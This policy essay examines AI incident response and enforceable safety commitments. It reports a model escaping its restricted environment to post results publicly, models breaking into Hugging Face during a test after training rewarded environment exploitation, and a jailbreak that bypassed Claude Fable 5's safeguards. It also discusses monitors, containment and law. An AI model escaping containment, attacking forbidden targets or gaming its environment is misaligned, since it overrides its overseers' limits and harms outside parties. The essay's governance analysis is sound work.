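OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had to withdraw after a limited number of employees had started using it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and it turned out to be much more persistent than earlier models, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. On one task, it had instructions to share its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted the results publicly on GitHub.

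OpenAI's tests before deployment had not detected this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work, then restored limited access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was good evidence that the safeguards worked on known failures but weak evidence about new ones, because OpenAI had designed them with the known failures in mind. The continued monitoring mattered more, and by 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

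The company quickly removed the GitHub posting, but competitors in a public contest to train small language models efficiently had already copied the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it. The method was harmless, but attack code would have been just as hard to take back.

No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out. The company appears to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. A developer that acts voluntarily can act quickly, but OpenAI's account gives no dates for the pause or the return, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did.

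### What went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had tested the models without the safeguards included in customers' versions, to measure the most they could do. That is good elicitation, but it left OpenAI relying on the isolation of the test environment, which failed.

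The break-in doesn't show that OpenAI's published capability estimate was too low. The company had rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and breaking into one company is not the same as defeating many well-defended systems. OpenAI did say the incident implied that abilities seen in tests also worked against real systems.

However, the test rested on an informal capability estimate, because whoever approved the environment had to assume that the models couldn't get out of it. OpenAI had evidence against this from late May, when an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

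The models' behaviour contributed too. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In a later test modelled on the incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Safeguards also reduced such behaviour. According to CyberScoop, when OpenAI tested non-public models with the settings of consumer ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

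The main mistake was therefore poor containment, made worse by training that encouraged the wrong behaviour and by warnings that didn't lead anyone to stop the test. A more accurate hacking score would not have fixed any of these problems. OpenAI instead tightened its network controls and monitoring, deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

The steps that correct low capability estimates, such as removing refusals and adding better tools, also make an escape more harmful. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on the public versions during their own break-ins. Developers need to isolate models more securely before they try stronger elicitation.

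### Orders from the European Commission

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with duties it has neglected, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have.

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, sets different conditions for these measures. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. The article doesn't repeat that condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could order a model off the market without the evaluation it needs before requiring a risk-reduction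 measure such as a new filter. It would probably struggle to defend such an order as necessary without strong evidence, so the difference may matter little in practice.

According to Cornelißen, the Commission usually begins with a structured dialogue and can make the commitments a provider offers there legally binding. The dialogue gives the provider a chance to propose a narrow repair before losing access to the market. It also takes time, which is a problem if attackers are already using the capability.

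On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Such an order would cover only the EU, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model unless the provider withdrew it worldwide. If the weights had been published, the Commission could order the provider to stop distributing them, but it would have no practical way to recover copies already downloaded.

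It is unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing, so these orders may not apply to them either. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said an unreleased research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack.

### The US export controls on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the United States cut off customers' access to a widely used model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

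On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The order relied on export-control law, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as a "deemed export". Commerce required a licence both for such access and for exports abroad, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

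The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order came after a trusted partner reported a jailbreak. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, identified the partner as Amazon. The government believed that the jailbreak gave Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos 5. Both sides agreed that the underlying model was dangerous, so the dispute was about how well the safeguards worked.

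The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used its models, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, two of them from other developers, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

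This is good evidence that Amazon's examples added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak could not have unlocked anything worse, because the examples set only a lower bound on what the method could achieve, just as a capability test does for a model. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result, although it says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

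Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

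Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. Without a published standard for ending the suspension, outsiders can't tell how much the new classifier mattered or whether the original safeguards would have met the standard.

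### Restricting first or waiting for proof

People who favour restricting first point out that most restrictions can be reversed, unlike some harms. Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks, but nobody can take back an attack method once it has spread. A thorough retest takes weeks, and a developer that waits for certainty leaves users exposed in the meantime. The Hugging Face attack is a strong example, because OpenAI had more than one warning before it happened.

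Those who prefer to wait for proof emphasise the harm false alarms can do. Anthropic objected to treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that this standard would stop almost all releases of advanced models, since no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Mint's Economist editorial adds that societies adapt better when AI improves gradually. If governments hold back several generations of models, the few organisations with access gain a great deal of power, and everyone else's capabilities jump suddenly when the models are eventually released.

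A simple calculation helps to identify what they disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected danger is real, *H* the weekly harm it would cause, *r* the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and *C* the restriction's weekly cost to legitimate users. Restricting before the retest is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Weak evidence can justify a mild restriction without justifying a severe one. Suppose a suspected danger would cause $100 million of harm a week if it is real. Blocking one function would prevent all the harm and cost users $2 million a week, while suspending the model would also prevent it but cost them $40 million a week. The developer should block the function if it thinks the danger is at least 2% likely to be real. It should suspend the model only if blocking the function is not an option and it thinks the danger is at least 40% likely.

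If attackers can do 90% of the same harm with other models, *r* is only 0.1. The probability needed to justify blocking the function then rises to 20%, and suspension would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. Anthropic and the government could both have been right, because Anthropic used its tests on other models mainly to argue that *r* was small, while the government was arguing from the jailbreak that *p* was high.

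The calculation is less helpful when the possible harm is enormous. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, *H* is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify suspension. But testers can never reduce the probability to zero, so a regulator that always followed this reasoning would never allow an advanced model. The regulator has to decide how much risk to accept, and it should do so before an emergency, while it still has time to explain its choice.

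Anthropic and its partners have proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Anthropic would start adding protections against the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately, but only "upon confirmation of severity". That leaves open what it should do during the hours or days before confirmation, when the danger may be greatest.

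The better policy is to restrict the suspected ability as soon as there is credible evidence, and to suspend the whole model only if a narrower measure won't work. Developers need to prepare for this by making sure they can identify their customers and send risky requests to an older model, so that they don't have to cut everyone off. Regulators also need the power to order a narrow repair quickly. The Economist editorial suggests that the US administration used export controls against Fable 5 because it had no other tool, although a user's nationality had little to do with whether the jailbreak worked.

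A restriction based on suspicion should also come with a retest date and a result that would end it. The developer in the previous section's example learned on 12 April 2027 of the score of 62. It could have immediately begun sending hacking requests to an older model, left everything else available, and committed to finishing the retest by 10 May. If the model then scored below 50 with the best tools available, the developer could lift the restriction. If it had published the weights in January, it could not have imposed this restriction on people running their own copies.

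## Making promised safeguards enforceable

If the developer in the last example promises to finish its retest by 10 May, the promise protects users only if the developer keeps it. Such a promise is a control commitment, which means the developer will apply a stated safeguard or restriction when a stated condition is met. Developers write most of these promises themselves and can usually rewrite them. A promise becomes binding if a law requires the developer to follow what it wrote, or if a regulator adopts the promise in a formal decision. Even then, someone has to show that the developer broke the promise, and vague wording can make that impossible.

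### Five parts of an enforceable promise

An enforceable promise needs a measurable condition, so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it applies. It must name a specific safeguard, because "appropriate mitigations" could mean anything from a warning label to a shutdown. It also needs a deadline, or a developer that has done nothing can claim to be working on the problem. Someone other than the developer must have access to the records and verify what happened. Breaking the promise must also have a consequence, or the developer will keep it only while it is convenient.

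The Preparedness Framework makes a promise directly relevant to low capability estimates. Because people keep finding better ways to use a model, OpenAI says it will monitor new elicitation techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed". It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, because OpenAI decides when a reassessment is needed and the sentence specifies no date or safeguard.

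The developer in the hacking example, whose justification fails at a score of 50, could write this instead:

> If anyone gets the model to solve 50 or more of the 100 tasks in our hacking test, using any tools, we will send all hacking requests to our previous model within two days of receiving the result. We will finish a full retest within 20 business days. An independent auditor will receive our logs and publish whether we met both deadlines. If we miss either one, we will stop the model from running code for any customer until the auditor confirms that we have done the work.

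When the researcher's score of 62 arrived on 12 April, the developer would have had until 14 April to redirect the requests and until about 10 May to finish the retest. The auditor could check whether the developer met both deadlines without judging how dangerous the model is. The wording still leaves some room for dispute over, for example, what counts as a hacking request or whether the researcher's result is genuine, so the developer should let the auditor settle those questions.

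This promise penalises slow action rather than the low estimate itself. A developer that made an honest mistake loses nothing extra by admitting it if it then does what it promised.

A precise number covers only the danger its author had in mind. A model that scores 45 on this test might still be excellent at a kind of attack the test leaves out. The developer should therefore also have a general duty to respond to serious new evidence, even though that duty will be harder to enforce.

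### What each legal route adds

SB 53 makes a large developer's own safety framework legally binding. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. A developer that fails to follow its framework violates the law even if no one gets hurt, and can face a civil penalty. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the Act doesn't specify how strict any of these must be.

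Developers may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check a condition that the public version leaves out.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duty from January 2027. Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028 to verify compliance, a task California leaves to its attorney general.

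Under Article 93(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during its dialogue with the European Commission. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Because it reads the commitments before accepting them, it can insist on a number or a date. It also has bargaining power because it can order measures if the offer is too weak. But the procedure starts only once the Commission has a concern about a model, so it won't improve the promises that developers make at an ordinary release.

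The EU AI Act is less clear about what happens if a provider breaks such a commitment. *Article 101* lists failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93 among the grounds for a fine, but doesn't separately mention commitments that the provider offered. The European Commission would probably treat the breach as an infringement of the Act, but a provider could contest that.

Promises under the voluntary Code of Practice have a weaker effect. The Commission must take them into account when it sets a fine, but the article doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. Presumably a signatory that kept its promises would pay less. Breaking the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, but a signatory that breaks it will need another way to show that it complied with the Act.

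The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. An auditor could still find that a company had broken its promises, and the embarrassment might change the company's behaviour.

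| Route | Who writes the promise | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer | The state's attorney general | The developer chooses how much to promise |
| Article 93(3) | The provider, subject to the Commission's acceptance | The European Commission | It applies only after the Commission has raised a concern |
| EU Code of Practice | Its drafters, with details from each signatory | The Commission, through the AI Act | A breach is not in itself a ground for a fine |
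| White House accord | The government and the companies | Nobody, in law | It has no legal consequence |

Ordinary consumer law may offer another way to enforce these promises. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), though that case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than a safety framework. A state could try a similar claim against a company that advertised a safeguard it never applied, but it might struggle to show that consumers relied on a technical policy few of them had read.

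### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53's duty began within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

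The argument was about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The risks column describes a model that gets around OpenAI's own monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction). The framework leaves unclear whether the safeguard is required only for models with long-range autonomy.

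The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, read the safeguard as unconditional. It alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by releasing the model without the required protection (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

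OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

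OpenAI's reading is possible. A model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape control, and another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's post from April 2025, had also adopted the stricter reading that High hacking ability triggers the misalignment safeguards, though it added "probably".

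A less noticed part of the framework also supports the Midas Project's position. It lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make when arguing that it has contained the risk from a misaligned model. On that reading, OpenAI should have presented its evidence on autonomy in a safeguards report, rather than treating a lack of autonomy as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report. The stricter reading is better, but a court could reasonably disagree.

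OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. It assumed the model might be High in hacking because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it admitted it had no robust tests or thresholds, yet it accepted weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. Outside evidence was mixed. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis.

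The promised safeguard therefore depended on another capability estimate that could have been too low. Clearer wording would have defined the condition, but OpenAI would still have decided whether its model met it. An enforceable version would have to name the test for autonomy and treat an inconclusive result as positive.

As far as is publicly known, California's attorney general has neither sued OpenAI over the complaint nor cleared the company. The office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't bring the case itself, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek the penalty.

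If the case reached a court, OpenAI's good faith might not be enough. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. The court would first have to decide what the framework required, and the Act doesn't explain how to read an unclear one. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them. That approach would suit safety frameworks, because the developer could have prevented the ambiguity and the public had only the published words. A court might still hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule with two plausible meanings.

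### The same framework after the Hugging Face break-in

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Critics told Nolan for a later Fortune article that the models also appeared to have reached the Critical level.

Johnston thought so too, but he said OpenAI could dispute it. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the break-in may not have involved the most severe kinds. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether its models had met the standard.

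Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. It was not a ruling on the earlier complaint.

The framework's strongest promise is also hard to test. OpenAI said that at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, as Astra approached that level, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether a pause of that length would satisfy the promise, because OpenAI also writes the standard that would end the halt. OpenAI could have fixed this in 2025 by publishing the standard in advance or by letting an outside body decide when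 OpenAI had met it.

### The freedom to rewrite a promise

A developer can also change the promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Act sets no standard for the justification.

The Act also does not specify which version applies before a developer publishes a change. If a developer dropped a safeguard on Monday and released a model on Tuesday, the public might keep reading the old promise for four weeks. California should hold developers to the published version until they replace it.

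Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced a published roadmap of safety goals alongside the Risk Reports.

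Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It said the company would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's doubts about how to test for thresholds are another reason not to make a pause automatic. A company that stopped because of a poor test could lose a lot without reducing the danger.

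The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors keep going. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so the new condition may never require anyone to stop. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

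OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause, but outsiders could partly check its conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. This is better than relaxing safeguards without explanation, although the least careful competitor could still cause every developer to lower its standards.

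Anthropic's reasoning supports a law that binds all leading developers better than it supports weaker promises. If they all had to stop under the same conditions, a company that kept its promise to stop would not fall behind a careless one. A state law can't fully achieve this because some competitors are abroad, but it can at least remove the excuse that another company in the same market faces no such rule.

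SB 53's rule on changes may not have applied to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for the California law. If the rule covers only that framework, Anthropic could have dropped the pause commitment without publishing the new policy or its reasons, though it did publish both.

### Do binding promises teach developers to promise less?

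Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most developers used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company's lawyers have reason to prefer "may consider" to "will" because it commits the company to less. Some developers had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

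These scores don't show that legal duties caused the vagueness. The study came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so developers wrote vague promises when most of them were still voluntary. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more than it promises.

On 28 May 2026, after the Midas complaint, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to address California's SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI can now argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework isn't enforceable under SB 53.

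The second document may have an innocent explanation, because the two sets of rules require information that the older framework didn't contain. The new document also covers serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. California could still argue that both documents count as frameworks, since SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But a developer with two documents could keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable one.

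Simple arithmetic helps to judge how strong the incentive is. Let *V* be what a promise is worth to the developer in trust from customers, employees and governments, *q* the chance that it will break the promise, and *F* the cost of being caught. Assuming that breaches always come to light, the developer gains from making the promise if

*V* > *q* × *F*.

Suppose a promise is worth $3 million to a developer that sees a 20% chance of breaking it. The expected cost of making the promise outweighs the benefit only if *F*, the cost of breaking it, is above $15 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single breach should not deter a large company from making promises, but it may not be enough to make the company keep them. Bad publicity and legal fees add to *F* and may worry the company more than the fine does.

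Some promises that disappear under this pressure are no great loss, because the developer never expected to keep them. The pressure is more worrying when it deters a developer that sincerely wants to build a safeguard but doesn't know whether it can. If the developer's chance of failure is 60%, a cost of just over $5 million is enough to discourage the promise. Such a developer could promise steps it controls, such as restricting access until the safeguard works, instead of promising a working safeguard by a certain date.

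A legislature can limit the retreat by setting minimum content for frameworks. It could require every capability threshold to come with all five parts of an enforceable promise. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so lawmakers could demand much more using only practices that already exist. The difficulty is partly political, since SB 53 is a slimmer successor to SB 1047, a bill with larger penalties that California's governor vetoed in 2024, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

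Minimum rules can also go out of date. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of what their frameworks should contain. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

A regulator could instead approve each framework before it takes effect, much as environmental agencies set emission limits in permits. An official reading OpenAI's table in 2025 might have asked whether the safeguard depended on autonomy, which would have prevented the later dispute. But approval requires expert staff, could delay improvements, and gives the developer a defence if the approved promise turns out to be too weak.

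A lighter version would let developers strengthen a promise immediately but require 60 days' notice before they weaken one, and the regulator could object. Some revisions would be hard to classify. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the pause but added regular reporting, and the company could describe the revision as a whole as an improvement, so the regulator would need to assess each promise separately.

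Audits work best on precise promises. An auditor can check whether a retest took 20 business days but can't easily find a breach of a promise to retest "as needed". Illinois could make its audits more useful by requiring auditors to publish a list of the promises they couldn't test. Developers would then have a reason to fix their vaguest wording, and legislators would know which minimum requirements to add.

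A minimum content requirement should come first, because the other two remedies depend on it. A regulator can't consistently approve frameworks without a standard to compare them with, and an auditor can't enforce an unwritten deadline. The requirement also has to cover whichever document the developer uses to decide on a release. Otherwise, the developer could meet every requirement in its compliance framework while making release decisions under a separate policy that it is free to rewrite.

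## Penalties for reporting too little

A developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still tell the public or a regulator too little about what its model can do. In California, New York and the EU, publishing a capability estimate that proves too low isn't an offence in itself, but it can be one if the developer knew or should have known at the time that the estimate was too low. Even then, the penalty may be too small to matter to a large company.

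### One weak test under four standards of fault

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks without giving it a debugger. The model solves 31, and the developer's threshold is 60. A tester warns her manager in writing that the result is unreliable, because a debugger nearly doubled the previous model's score. Repeating the test with a debugger would take two weeks. The manager decides not to wait, and the developer states in a published summary that the model scored "well below our threshold" and poses no catastrophic risk. Three months later, outside researchers add a debugger and the model solves 62.

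The developer reported its score accurately. What misled readers was the impression that 31 showed roughly what the model could do.

Under strict liability, the developer's state of mind doesn't matter. The state only has to show that the summary was misleading, so the developer is liable even if nobody raised a doubt and no competent tester could have known better.

Negligence means taking less care than a competent developer would. The developer is also liable under this standard, because competent testers give a model the tools an attacker would use. The tester's warning makes the state's case easier to prove, but the state could probably win without it.

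Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. The warning is essential because it shows that the manager knew the score might be far too low. Saving two weeks is a poor reason to publish it anyway.

Knowledge is the hardest standard to apply. The developer never measured 62, so it can argue that it didn't know what the model could do. That defence should work if the state must prove that the developer knew the model's real ability, but it should fail if the state only has to prove that the developer knew its summary was misleading, because the manager knew about the missing debugger and the summary left it out.

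Small changes to the facts change the results:

| What the developer did | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the best methods of the time and missed the ability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Forgot the debugger, and nobody noticed | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Received the tester's warning and published anyway | Liable | Liable | Liable | Disputed |
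| Measured 62 and published 31 | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

A knowledge standard gives the developer a reason to avoid the better test. If it had spent the two weeks and measured 62, publishing 31 would have been a lie. Because it didn't run the test, it can still argue that it didn't know 31 was too low. The drawback of strict liability is that a careful developer that rechecks an old estimate and finds it too low would prove the offence against itself.

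Negligence is the best of the four standards for capability estimates, because it excuses honest errors without rewarding ignorance. But a court has to decide what counts as competent testing, and it may base that decision on what other developers do. In 2025, three leading developers all gave their models only one attempt at tests of AI research ability. Any of them could have defended this as normal practice, no matter how much it lowered the scores.

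### What the three laws prohibit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The Act excuses such a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

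A developer has to meet both conditions, so sincerely believing the result of a careless test isn't enough. This makes the rule much like a negligence standard. In the invented case, the manager may have honestly thought the model was harmless, but it wasn't reasonable to publish the score without mentioning the warning. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts often put that burden on the party relying on an exception, which would make sense here because the developer has the test records.

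The ban covers only statements that are materially misleading and concern catastrophic risk. A score of 31 that should have been 33 would hardly be material when the threshold is 60. The Act uses "catastrophic risk" only for disasters, so a developer that understated how well its model could hack small businesses might not break this rule.

Only large developers face the Act's civil penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but owe no penalty under it. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a developer repeats one misleading sentence in a system card, a blog post and a letter to a regulator, a court might find one violation or three. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on a breach's severity and duration, but the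 Act mentions only severity.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were harsher. The bill's authors added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Without the exception, the ban would have imposed something close to strict liability.

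New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited only "knowingly" false or misleading statements and omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's ban and its exception almost word for word. From January 2027, the state won't need to prove that a developer knew its statement was false.

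Morrison Foerster reports that the same amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The amended ban also no longer mentions omissions. Leaving out an important fact can still make a statement misleading, as it did in the invented case, but the ban does not cover a developer that makes no statement at all.

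The EU allows much larger fines. Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission fine a provider that acted "intentionally or negligently" up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Grounds for a fine include infringing the Act and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

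The article mentions such information in the same clause as the Commission's formal requests, so it probably covers answers to those requests rather than everything a provider publishes. If the Commission asked the invented developer for its test records and the developer left out the tester's warning, its answer would be incomplete. A misleading summary on the developer's website would be harder to punish, because the Commission would probably have to show that the developer had failed in another duty, such as its duty to evaluate the model properly.

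The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A million dollars against 3% of turnover

A penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if the expected cost of understating exceeds the gain. Let *d* be the chance that the developer has to pay, *F* the size of the penalty, and *G* what the developer gains by understating. The condition is

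*d* × *F* > *G*.

A developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion and a 20% chance of paying the maximum penalty would face an expected penalty of $200,000 (0.2 × $1 million) for a single violation in California. In the EU, where the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or €900 million, the expected fine would be €180 million, about 900 times as much if a dollar and a euro are treated as equal.

In the hypothetical case, the developer avoided a two-week delay. If the new model increases its annual turnover by a tenth, or €3 billion, the delay would have cost about €115 million in sales. The EU fine is large enough to deter the developer from underreporting, but the Californian penalty would be too small even if detection were certain.

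By the same figures, the EU fine outweighs the sales lost in a delay of up to about 22 days, and California's outweighs about 35 minutes of sales. New York could fine a developer $4 million for two violations, which makes the expected penalty $800,000, or about 2 hours and 20 minutes of sales. If the weak test also saved the developer a further four weeks of work on stronger safeguards, the gain would rise to about €345 million, and even the EU's maximum fine would be too low to outweigh it.

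These figures exaggerate the gain, because a developer doesn't lose every sale it postpones and has to pay for the computers that run the model. But even if the real gain were a tenth as large, California's penalty would still be less than a developer gains by avoiding six hours of delay. Few offenders pay the maximum, which weakens the deterrent, but lost trust and legal costs add to it.

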